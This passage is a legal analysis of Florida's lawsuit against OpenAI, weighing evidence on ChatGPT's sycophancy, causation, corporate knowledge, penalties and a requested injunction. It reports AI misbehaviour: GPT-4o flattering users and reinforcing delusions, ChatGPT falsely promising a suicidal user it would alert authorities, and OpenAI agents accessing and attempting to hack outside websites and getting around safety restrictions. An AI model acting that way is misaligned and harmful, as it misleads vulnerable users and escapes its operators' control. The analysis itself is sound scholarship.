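The estimates also depend on software that searches an enormous number of conversations for rare events. If it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce 800,000 false cases a week. OpenAI cautioned that conversations containing these events are hard to detect and measure.

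To find out how many people ChatGPT harmed, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people if they had used a safer chatbot or none at all. The estimates do help Florida with foreseeability, because a company that counts suicidal users by the million can't plausibly say it never expected a suicidal person to use its product.

### Flattery and therapy

The best recent evidence on sycophancy comes from experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. They found that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then had volunteers discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a less flattering AI. People who talked to the flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they trusted the AI more.

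The researchers controlled the flattery, so they could show that it caused the change. None of the studies in Florida's complaint can show causation for the harms it alleges. A stubborn attitude after an argument is very different from a suicide or a psychotic breakdown, but the experiments make it more plausible that a chatbot could gradually strengthen a delusion, as Florida says happened to Allan Brooks.

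Chatbots can also help. In a 2025 randomized trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot. After four weeks, the users' symptoms had improved considerably more than those of people still waiting for access. But experts built Therabot for this purpose and staff monitored its conversations, so OpenAI can't assume that ChatGPT would produce the same results.

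Anecdotes also suggest both harm and benefit. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said it had kept them from suicide. Their accounts have the same weakness as Florida's cases, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. A jury that gives weight to Florida's cases should probably give some to the students' accounts as well.

Florida cites a 2026 study in which people who consulted AI about symptoms did no better at identifying the illness than people who didn't. That undermines OpenAI's advertising, but an AI that leaves people about as well informed as before hasn't harmed them on average. When researchers gave the same models the full details directly, the models correctly identified the illnesses in about 95% of cases, so much of the difficulty lay in the conversation between people and the models.

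### Someone else's decision

When a person's act follows a company's mistake, the company can argue that the act was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the mistake and the injury. Courts have traditionally treated suicide this way unless the defendant had a special responsibility for the person, as a hospital or prison does. They have often treated a stranger's crime similarly. The main exception is an act the defendant should have foreseen, especially if the risk of that act was what made the defendant's conduct careless.

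Florida's courts have applied these ideas less rigidly than OpenAI might like. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), the state's supreme court let a family sue a doctor over a patient's suicide at home. The court accepted that the doctor had no duty to prevent the suicide, since the patient wasn't in his custody, but said he did have a duty to treat her competently. A jury could decide whether a breach of that duty had caused her death. The Florida Attorney General's Office could argue that OpenAI likewise had a duty to design ChatGPT with reasonable care. The weakness of the comparison is that a doctor agrees to treat a patient, while OpenAI offers a general-purpose chatbot.

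In the Garcia case, Character.AI cited old suits over songs and games. Those works were the same for everyone, and their makers had no way of knowing that a particular listener or player was in danger. A chatbot receives the user's description of his state of mind and can change its answer accordingly. That makes a suicide much easier to foresee, at least when the user has said plainly what he intends.

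When the harm is a crime, the most useful precedent for plaintiffs is *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). K-Mart sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's supreme court ruled that the store could be liable even though the buyer had committed the crime. The clerk could see that the buyer was drunk, whereas no OpenAI employee is known to have read the Florida State gunman's conversations before the attack.

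Florida lists a series of deaths and attacks to show that OpenAI should have expected more, but most of them happened after the Florida State shooting in April 2025. The bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 came earlier, as did the death of Sewell Setzer, who had used another company's chatbot. What OpenAI learned after the shooting can't show that it should have foreseen it, though it would help Florida in the case of the two University of South Florida students killed in 2026. But the advice Florida quotes in that case is about concealing a crime, so it couldn't have caused the deaths unless the killer asked for it beforehand and it encouraged him to go ahead.

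### Could OpenAI have prevented the Florida State shooting?

Vandana Joshi's suit is the first in which a Florida court may have to answer these questions about ChatGPT. Law360 reported that OpenAI denies it could have known the gunman's plans or had any duty to warn. On the duty to warn, OpenAI can cite *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), in which a Florida appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for not warning the victim of a dangerous patient. It is hard to see why a software company should have that duty if a psychiatrist who knows the patient well does not.

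Joshi argues in her complaint that ChatGPT took part in planning the attack and that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human" to expect violence. She says that either ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or OpenAI never designed it to do so. This argument fits Florida law better than a claim that OpenAI merely failed to warn, because Florida generally requires anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others to take reasonable care.

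Much depends on what the accused gunman asked. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors allege ChatGPT told him where and when he could find the most victims. The Florida Attorney General's Office mentions only an innocent-sounding question about when the student union was busiest. If he mentioned victims in the same conversation, OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known becomes very weak. He has pleaded not guilty, PBS reported, so a criminal trial may produce the full logs before this case does.

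Even if OpenAI was careless, Joshi must show that its carelessness caused the harm. According to CyberScoop, she claims a "direct causal connection" and calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition a "substantial factor" in the harm. She makes two arguments for this.

One argument is that ChatGPT should have refused to help. But if the facts it gave were publicly available, as OpenAI says, a refusal might only have sent the shooter to a search engine. Joshi's account also helps OpenAI on some points. She says that he got the guns from his stepmother, and that the weapon ChatGPT explained to him just before the attack failed to fire, so that answer can't have caused any of the deaths. But she alleges that ChatGPT had also explained the other gun. She could also argue that months of willing conversation sustained his plan in a way that a search engine wouldn't have.

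The other argument is that OpenAI should have had people review dangerous conversations and alert the police. For that to save Joshi's husband, the software would have had to flag the gunman, a reviewer would have had to take the warning seriously, OpenAI would have had to report him, and the police would have had to find him and have grounds to act before the attack. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 41%, which is below the "more likely than not" threshold. Joshi's best response is that the conversations went on for months, which would have given OpenAI several chances to notice.

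The review system would also reduce other users' privacy. As with OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, even very accurate software would mostly flag people who were never going to hurt anyone, and OpenAI would send some of their private conversations to the police.

### Which counts need proof of injury

Florida can avoid most of these difficulties in its deception count, which doesn't require proof that anyone was physically hurt. The tests with fake 13-year-olds are useful evidence for this count. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers to about half of their dangerous questions, a promise that it keeps teenagers safe "by default" looks misleading, at least if OpenAI was making that promise about the version tested. The children's privacy count requires even less proof, because collecting a young child's data without the required consent is itself the violation.

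The unfair practices count falls in between, because many small losses can add up to the substantial injury it requires. Evidence that students learn less, or that flattery persuades people to buy subscriptions, as Brooks did, might be enough without proof that ChatGPT caused any deaths.

For negligence, gross negligence and both product liability counts, Florida must prove actual injuries and show that ChatGPT caused them. The Florida Attorney General's Office says little about how ChatGPT caused them, apart from asserting that OpenAI's conduct was a "proximate cause and a substantial factor". The fraud count also requires proof of reliance. A few complete transcripts of ChatGPT conversations from Florida would probably help with all five counts more than another survey would.

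Florida's public nuisance claim alleges damage to the health of the whole state, which no transcript can prove. The best evidence may be on OpenAI's servers. Technology companies often give a new version of a product to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. If OpenAI did this with a more flattering model and recorded signs of distress in both groups, Florida could use discovery to obtain the results. The state would then have evidence from a randomized experiment on real users, which the states never had against the tobacco companies.

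## What OpenAI knew and what it told the public

The cigarette companies' internal documents showed that they knew nicotine was addictive while they denied it in public. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of similarly "concealing serious risks". To prove this, Florida would have to show that OpenAI knew of a particular danger while it was misleading people about it. Some of Florida's counts require less, but the fraud count and the tobacco comparison both depend on actual knowledge.

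All of Florida's evidence was public before the state sued, including testimony in a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed the company's move away from its non-profit origins. The state's lawyers don't match each item to a particular promise, but these are the closest pairings:

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Safety claim it may contradict |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 might give advice on crimes | OpenAI's technical report | "Built with safety in mind" |
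| OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week in 2024 | Press reports quoting employees | That ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing |
| Safety staff left, and some complained about priorities | The New Yorker, other press reports and a social media post | Safety is "core to our mission" |
| Former directors accused Altman of lying to them | Testimony in Musk's suit, a podcast and The New Yorker | Safety is "core to our mission" |
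| In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that an update had made GPT-4o too agreeable | OpenAI's website | "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" |

The dates weaken the last pairing. Florida took the promise about teenagers from a LinkedIn post. LinkedIn encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, which dates this one to 9 April 2026, about a year after Adam Raine's death and the Florida State shooting. ChatGPT had newer models by then, so GPT-4o's faults don't show that the promise was false when OpenAI made it. Florida needs an earlier promise or evidence about the later models.

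### A danger OpenAI published itself

OpenAI warned in its report on GPT-4 that, given an unsafe request, the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". The Florida Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI has therefore known for years that ChatGPT can advise people on dangerous acts. That seems right, and OpenAI will have a hard time claiming that nobody expected such answers.

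But Florida's lawyers edited the quotation misleadingly. Their version begins with "As with prior GPT models", which in the original begins a sentence about how OpenAI trains its models to behave better. OpenAI also said in the report that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. It was admitting a remaining weakness in a product it said it had improved.

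OpenAI published a report describing the risk, which is good evidence that the company knew about the risk but poor evidence that it hid it. If a cigarette maker had published its nicotine research in 1963, the states could hardly have accused it of keeping that research secret. But OpenAI wrote the report for researchers, and few parents would come across it. Parents instead saw the company's page about parental controls, which carried the words "Built with safety in mind", according to Orlando Weekly. The report therefore helps OpenAI against the charge of fraud much more than against the claim that it failed to warn families.

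Florida could have used a more relevant publication, the safety report on GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI noted in it that people might form social relationships with the model and need less contact with other humans. Some early testers had already used language that suggested a bond with it. OpenAI had therefore described a risk close to the one Florida alleges eight months before Raine died. But the report was public, so it is weak evidence of concealment, like the publication Florida did use.

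The complaint spends more time on Altman's fears about the end of the world. It quotes his 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and his description of the guns, gold and gas masks he keeps in case AI attacks. Jurors may well find these remarks disturbing, but they are about a future superintelligence and don't show that he knew a chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to harm himself. The tobacco memos were about harm from the product the companies were already selling.

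### One week for GPT-4o

The most damaging allegation in the complaint, if Florida can prove it, is that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The state also says that OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks new models for catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

These quotations come from a July 2024 Washington Post article, which the complaint cites through another website's summary. Florida's lawyers don't mention two other statements in the article. The same team member said a week had been long enough to complete the tests, and OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

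The preparedness team looked for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which differ from the alleged harm. It could have spent months testing GPT-4o without checking how it treats a suicidal 16-year-old after weeks of conversation. Florida would have to identify a test that would have revealed this problem and show that OpenAI skipped it to meet the launch date. The complaint also says that OpenAI's safety framework required outside auditors for high-risk systems, but OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk.

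Altman has been fairly open about releasing products before all the risks are clear. On the day Raine died, he told a TED audience that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" while "the stakes are relatively low". A parent who had heard this might have read the page about parental controls differently.

### What former staff and directors said

Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, resigned within days of GPT-4o's release and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had already told the board in an email that the company was putting products and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third. According to the complaint, Altman had promised Leike's team 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but the team received 1% or 2%, mostly on old chips.

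The email contradicts "core to our mission" about as directly as such a vague phrase allows. But Leike's team studied AI systems that didn't exist yet, so its lack of computers gives a jury little evidence of what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT and teenagers. Florida tries to connect the two in a footnote asserting that the rushed review of GPT-4o drove out Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but it cites no source.

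Two former OpenAI directors have accused Altman of dishonesty. Tasha McCauley testified in Musk's suit that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying", and Helen Toner said on a podcast that he had sometimes lied to the board outright. McCauley's statement carries more weight because she made it under oath, but neither statement is about an injured user.

In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but when directors asked for proof, they learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them. In 2023, he allegedly told a colleague that the company's top lawyer had said a new model didn't need a safety review. When someone checked, the lawyer was "confused where sam got that impression".

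If both accounts are true, Altman knew that OpenAI hadn't completed certain reviews, and the law normally treats a chief executive's knowledge as the company's. Florida would still need to find out what the missing reviews would have covered. The investigation that followed Altman's dismissal and return won't help much, since people close to it say nobody wrote a report.

### The update that flattered users

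On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and said on its website that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

Florida treats OpenAI's admission about the update as an admission about GPT-4o in general, and lists Raine among the model's victims. But Raine died on 11 April and the Florida State shooting took place on 17 April, both before the update, so it can't have contributed to either. GPT-4o may already have been too agreeable, as many users complained, but the admission doesn't establish that it was or that OpenAI knew.

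A second post, in early May, helps the state more. OpenAI revealed that some expert testers had sensed something wrong with the model's behaviour before release. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its measurements looked good and users who tried the new version liked it. So OpenAI received a warning and gave more weight to the product's popularity, which is part of what the states accused the cigarette companies of doing. But OpenAI reversed the decision within days and published an account of its mistake, which the cigarette companies didn't do.

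The admission matters most for people who came to harm later. Allan Brooks had weeks of delusional conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and it still flattered him constantly. Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, died by suicide that August. By then OpenAI couldn't plausibly claim not to know about the problem. Florida should probably build its case around people like Enneking instead of relying heavily on Raine.

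The complaint in Enneking's case also alleges that ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, and then didn't. OpenAI could answer that the model generated the promise and no employee approved it. A jury might find that a weak excuse, especially if the company knew its chatbot misdescribed its safety features.

Later the same month, after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Of everything it has published, this best fits Raine's months of conversations. If staff had discovered the weakness before he died, Florida would have a much stronger argument that the company failed to disclose a known danger.

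### The safeguards OpenAI added

The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 work only if the parent's and child's accounts are linked. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice. The parent can't read the conversations but may receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress.

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which is supposed to close that gap. The software uses signals such as the times of day an account is active to estimate whether the user is under 18. If it classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, without a parent having to do anything. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age.

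OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its LinkedIn post, because some protection did apply by default by April 2026, and "helps keep teens safe" is a weaker claim than "keeps teens safe". The Florida Attorney General's Office doesn't discuss age prediction in its complaint, but says the free version has no age verification "whatsoever". Both sides could be right, because estimating someone's age isn't the same as verifying it. A teenager who writes like an adult might get past the software, though it's unclear how often that happens.

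Florida's September motion for an injunction still alleged that OpenAI lacked adequate measures to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Walker and Lotz. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied only in general terms, saying that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". As of early December, there was no public sign of an independent test that might settle the disagreement.

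Florida may have trouble asking a jury why OpenAI didn't add the new safeguards sooner. The state's evidence law generally doesn't let a plaintiff use improvements made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker careless, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix their products. But if OpenAI claimed that age prediction had been impossible in 2024, Florida could use the later tool to argue that it had been possible.

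### What other lawsuits have brought out

By early December, Florida had not publicly cited any internal document that OpenAI handed over in the civil case. Florida's criminal prosecutors had reviewed the accused Florida State gunman's ChatGPT logs before the state sued, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The civil complaint, however, quotes his conversations only from the widow's lawsuit.

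Private plaintiffs have obtained more evidence. Musk's suit produced the directors' testimony and the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who asked himself in 2017, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The diary helps explain a motive, but it contains nothing about danger to users.

The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have obtained internal warnings. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. These messages don't concern children, but they show that OpenAI's staff put candid warnings in writing and that a court is willing to unseal them.

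Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers also want the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work. Although this is only an accusation, Florida will want to know early which logs OpenAI has kept and how it can search them.

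The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may reveal the most about what OpenAI knew. The attack in February 2026 killed eight people and injured 27, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. Employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company closed the account without doing so. OpenAI argues in the Florida State case that it could not have known the gunman's plans, but that argument is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker's conversations had alarmed its own staff.

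On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a request by OpenAI and Altman to keep the attacker's conversations secret. She ordered their release on 8 December but allowed OpenAI to black out advice on making weapons (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The logs should show what ChatGPT wrote, but the families will need employees' messages about the account to learn what OpenAI understood.

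Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, could help the state make such material public. It bars Florida's courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. OpenAI would probably object that ChatGPT isn't a hazard or a product, so the judge might have to consider both questions long before a trial.

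### Incidents OpenAI may not have noticed

The September motion relies on newer evidence about AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. Florida cites an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department website and attempted hacks of US government sites. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, when the public knew of only dozens.

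That gap looks more like concealment than anything in the original complaint does. But the figure covers two companies, and Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Many of Florida's individual examples also come from OpenAI's own disclosures.

*Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of the incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. This supports Florida's argument that the company can't control its technology. It weakens the argument that OpenAI hid what it knew, because a company can't conceal incidents it doesn't know about, though it may still have been careless in failing to notice them. The incidents also have little to do with how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

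### The document Florida needs

A memo as damaging as the tobacco papers would have to describe a danger to ChatGPT's ordinary users, reach someone with the power to act, and come before OpenAI told the public something different. One example would be a safety researcher's report in early 2025 that the safeguards failed after long conversations about suicide, which an executive then decided to leave out of the page for parents. An internal comparison of a flattering model with a milder one would be just as damaging if OpenAI saw signs of distress and released the flattering version anyway. Florida could also use that comparison to prove causation.

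OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, and somebody presumably checked that claim before it was published. The best evidence for the deception count would be emails showing that a safety employee objected that the claim wasn't true and the company published it anyway. Florida could use them to show both knowledge and deception. Discovery could also turn up evidence that supported the claim, such as test results, which OpenAI would be eager to show a jury.

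## What a court could order OpenAI to pay or change

If Florida proves that OpenAI wilfully broke FDUTPA, the penalty could be anything from a few hundred thousand dollars to tens of billions, because the $10,000 maximum applies to each violation and the statute doesn't specify how to count violations.

### Counting violations

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT has "millions of users" in the state, including tens of thousands of children under 13. It gives no exact numbers, so the counts in this table are only illustrations:

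| What counts as one violation | Illustrative count | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement or web page | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each child under 13 | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Each paying subscriber in Florida | 500,000 | $5 billion |
| Each user in Florida | 5 million | $50 billion |

Counting children is the easiest method to defend, at least for the privacy claim, because each child whose data OpenAI unlawfully collected looks like a separate violation. Florida could claim two violations per child, one for the missing consent and one for the failure to notify parents, which would double the maximum to $600 million. But the state would need evidence of the number of children affected, and if OpenAI's age checks were as weak as Florida alleges, nobody has a reliable list.

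For the deception count, OpenAI will probably argue that a promise it published once is one violation. Florida can answer that the company deceived everyone who read the promise, but it would then have to show how many Floridians saw it. A post on LinkedIn, a professional network, probably reached only a small share of parents. Counting every user as a violation is the hardest to justify, because many users are adults who never read anything OpenAI wrote about teenagers.

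The judge doesn't have to impose the maximum. FDUTPA also lets a court waive the penalty if the company has already repaid the customers it harmed. In a California case over pelvic mesh implants, a judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250, half the maximum, for each misleading brochure or other communication. An appeals court cut the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022 because the state hadn't proved what the company's sales staff told doctors in conversation.

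The US and Florida constitutions also forbid excessive fines. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence. Suppose 500,000 Floridians pay OpenAI $20 a month, or $120 million a year. A $50 billion penalty would equal more than 400 years of that income, and an appeals court would be very unlikely to uphold it. A $300 million penalty would equal two and a half years, which a court might accept if the company had knowingly misled parents. Even so, a judge in New Mexico let $25 billion stand against Meta after cutting a far larger sum, so OpenAI can't assume that a court will reduce a penalty to an amount the company considers reasonable.

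### Damages without a bill

Florida is much less prepared to prove damages against OpenAI than the states were against tobacco companies. The states could point to their Medicaid bills, but the Florida Attorney General's Office gives no figure for the economic costs it alleges.

Florida may have trouble proving a large loss of its own. Suppose the state spends $200 million a year treating teenagers who harm themselves, and researchers showed that chatbots cause 2% of those cases. The state's loss would be $4 million a year, which might not cover the cost of proving it. Florida also can't simply claim the families' losses, because those claims generally belong to the families. And many courts don't let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services, such as policing, from a wrongdoer unless a statute allows it.

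FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury and death. Its "actual damages" are normally the difference in value between what the customer was promised and what the customer got. If a parent paid $20 a month for a subscription that was worth only $15 without the promised safeguards, the damages would be $60 a year. For 100,000 such parents, the total would be $6 million a year. People who used ChatGPT for free have no price to recover, although Florida might try to put a value on their data.

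Florida also asks for treble damages without identifying a law that provides them, and FDUTPA doesn't. It has a firmer basis for requesting punitive damages, but state law generally caps those at $500,000 or three times the compensatory damages, whichever is greater. The cap is higher if executives knew of the danger and acted only for unreasonable financial gain, and there is no cap if the defendant intended to cause harm. In the tobacco case, Florida sought punitive damages more than eight times as large as its medical costs. If it can prove only a small loss this time, the penalties are likely to matter much more than the damages.

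### What ending a nuisance would require

Florida hasn't described a change to ChatGPT comparable to a filter on a polluting factory. A judge can require the filter, and inspectors can check whether the smoke has stopped. The harms Florida alleges range from violence to cognitive decline, and a change that reduced one might do nothing about the others. For example, blocking discussion of suicide methods wouldn't stop students from using ChatGPT to write their essays.

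Florida could instead ask for money to fund future services, such as counselling in schools. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay for services as part of the ruling there. Florida would not have to prove what it spent on counselling in the past, but the judge would still need some estimate of how many students require it because of ChatGPT, which depends on the evidence of causation.

The statutes Florida relies on fit a chatbot awkwardly. Section 60.05 lets the attorney general sue over nuisances defined in another section, which mostly concerns buildings and other places where people break the law or endanger public health. Section 823.01 covers anything that injures the health of citizens in general, but it is a criminal provision. Florida also relies on common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, so it doesn't have to persuade a judge that ChatGPT counts as a place.

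### The opioid cases

Thousands of state and local governments made similar claims against the companies that made, distributed and sold prescription opioids, and some won. In 2022 a federal judge found that Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco because its pharmacies filled suspicious prescriptions without checking them properly. The company later settled for $230 million. Florida's own opioid suit against Walgreens, also in 2022, ended in a $683 million settlement a few weeks into the trial. Uthmeier's office therefore has good reason to think that a nuisance claim can bring in money, even if an appeals court might have rejected it.

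Two state supreme courts have rejected such claims. In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for deceptively marketing opioids, but the state's highest court overturned the order in 2021. The justices held that nuisance law doesn't cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. They reasoned that the company didn't control the pills after selling them, that the injuries were to individuals rather than to a right the public shares, and that a manufacturer could otherwise be liable forever for whatever its customers did.

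In Ohio, a jury found that three pharmacy chains caused a nuisance in two counties, and a federal judge ordered them to pay $650 million over 15 years. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. Florida has no such general statute, so the Oklahoma decision is the more serious threat to Florida's case. Neither decision binds a Florida judge, and courts still disagree. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a nuisance suit by a West Virginia city and county against three opioid distributors, after a trial judge had rejected it.

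The argument about control, which helped Johnson & Johnson, is much weaker for OpenAI. A drug company can't change a pill it has already sold, but OpenAI controls the servers that run ChatGPT and can change ChatGPT for every user at once, as it did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI will have more success with the argument about public rights, because each user has a separate conversation with ChatGPT and most of those conversations hurt nobody.

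### Florida's precedent on guns

A Florida decision about guns may be the bigger obstacle. In 1999 Miami-Dade County and its mayor, Alex Penelas, sued gun makers, dealers and trade groups to make them pay for the public costs of shootings and make their guns safer. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the companies didn't control the people who fired the guns. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a state appeals court in Miami upheld the dismissal. It said the county's request for an order to redesign guns was an attempt to regulate them through the courts, and that only the legislature could regulate them. Florida's supreme court declined to review the decision.

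OpenAI could say almost the same about the Highlands County case. Uthmeier wants a judge to order changes to a lawful product when Florida's legislators haven't required them, and criminals caused some of the deaths he cites. Unless another Florida appeals court has disagreed with *Penelas*, a trial judge in Highlands County would normally have to follow it. The Sixth District, the appeals court for that county, is free to reach its own conclusion.

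Uthmeier's lawyers have two good answers. First, Florida law reserved gun regulation for the state legislature, so the county was exceeding its power, while the attorney general is enforcing a consumer statute that the legislature wrote. Second, the gun makers couldn't intervene when someone loaded a weapon, whereas OpenAI's software takes part in every conversation. The second answer works better for self-harm than for shootings, because the Miami judges were concerned with a third person's decision to kill. If Florida keeps the nuisance count, it would be wise to build it around teenagers who harmed themselves.

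### The request for a temporary injunction

In its June complaint, Florida asked for fairly modest permanent orders. OpenAI would have to obey the rules on collecting data from children under 13, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, warn users about them and end the practices that broke state law. The motion of 28 September goes considerably further. According to Stan, Florida wants the court to prohibit OpenAI from:

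- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy;
- making ChatGPT seem human, including through first-person language;
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the limits on new models and on minors would also apply to Altman. He could therefore face contempt proceedings personally if he disobeyed them.

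Florida mainly argues that OpenAI can't regulate its own technology. Walker and Lotz report that the state cites incidents in which the company's models got around safety restrictions or entered other organizations' computers. The state also alleges that OpenAI still breaks the children's privacy rules and does too little to keep minors away. The motion quotes researchers whose first reaction to ChatGPT's behaviour with minors was "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said this about the group's 2025 tests. An injunction is supposed to prevent future harm, so Florida needs to show how ChatGPT treats teenagers now.

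Florida's courts apply a four-part test to such requests. The state must show that it is substantially likely to win, that other legal remedies such as money would be inadequate, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the order would serve the public interest.

Florida is much more likely to win some of the terms it seeks than others. The ban on misleading safety claims rests on the deception count, which is one of Florida's strongest. The limit on new models has a much weaker basis because FDUTPA applies only to trade or commerce, and a company training a model it hasn't yet offered to anyone isn't obviously engaged in either. Florida could reply that OpenAI builds models in order to sell them and that the complaint already objects to inadequate testing, but that better supports restricting the release of models than their development.

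Irreparable harm and the lack of another remedy may be easier to show. Money can't restore a dead child, and Florida's appeals courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government enforces a law that protects the public. OpenAI can point out that Florida didn't ask for an injunction in the month between filing the suit and the company removing it to federal court. The state has a decent excuse for the delay after that, because it spent the summer trying to get the case back to state court and filed the motion soon after it succeeded.

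Shortly before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was voluntarily pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Walker and Lotz. A judge might conclude that the pause made an order unnecessary, but OpenAI could resume training whenever it liked. Having chosen to pause, OpenAI will also find it harder to argue that any delay would be ruinous.

The ban on minors raises the hardest questions about the public interest. Florida's 2024 social media law keeps children under 14 off certain platforms and lets 14- and 15-year-olds join with a parent's consent. Uthmeier is asking for a stricter rule on ChatGPT that would shut out even 17-year-olds whose parents want them to use it for school. OpenAI might also have to check the age of every adult in the state. Some of the excluded teenagers would move to another company's chatbot, which might be worse. Requiring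 parents to approve and supervise the account would be easier to defend.

Two other terms may be too vague to enforce. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. If ChatGPT explains a chemistry problem and then asks whether the student wants another, it prolongs the conversation but may also be teaching. A ban on the word "I" would be clear enough, but it would restrict how ChatGPT phrases almost every answer, so OpenAI would challenge it on free speech grounds.

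OpenAI's spokesman called for industry-wide policies in his statement to Walker and Lotz but didn't address the individual terms. By early December, more than two months after the motion, there was no report of a hearing or a ruling. Whoever loses the motion can appeal immediately, because Florida allows appeals from orders that grant or deny injunctions. The motion could therefore produce the state's first appellate decision on a chatbot long before a trial.

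### Can a Florida judge restrain work in California?

If the court has jurisdiction over OpenAI, it can order the company to do or stop doing things outside Florida, just as a judge in a custody dispute can order a parent to bring a child back from another state. The court can fine OpenAI for disobeying, and because OpenAI has millions of users in Florida, it couldn't easily ignore the fines. But OpenAI could ask an appeals court to suspend the order, and California's courts probably wouldn't have to enforce a temporary injunction, because it isn't a final judgment.

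A judge may have reasons not to use that power. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. The Constitution also limits how far one state can burden business in the rest of the country. A model OpenAI trains in California or Texas may serve users everywhere, so if a Florida judge stopped the training, people in Ohio, who had no say in choosing Uthmeier or the judge, would lose the model too.

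The first term of Florida's motion goes further than the aims the state has described. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asked the court to stop OpenAI's unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". Sutton likewise describes the September request as an effort to restrict how the company operates ChatGPT in Florida. A judge could respect that limit by barring OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until an independent laboratory had tested it. Meanwhile, OpenAI could finish the model and release it in other states. The company might decide for commercial reasons to pass the test before releasing the model anywhere, but the order would not require that.

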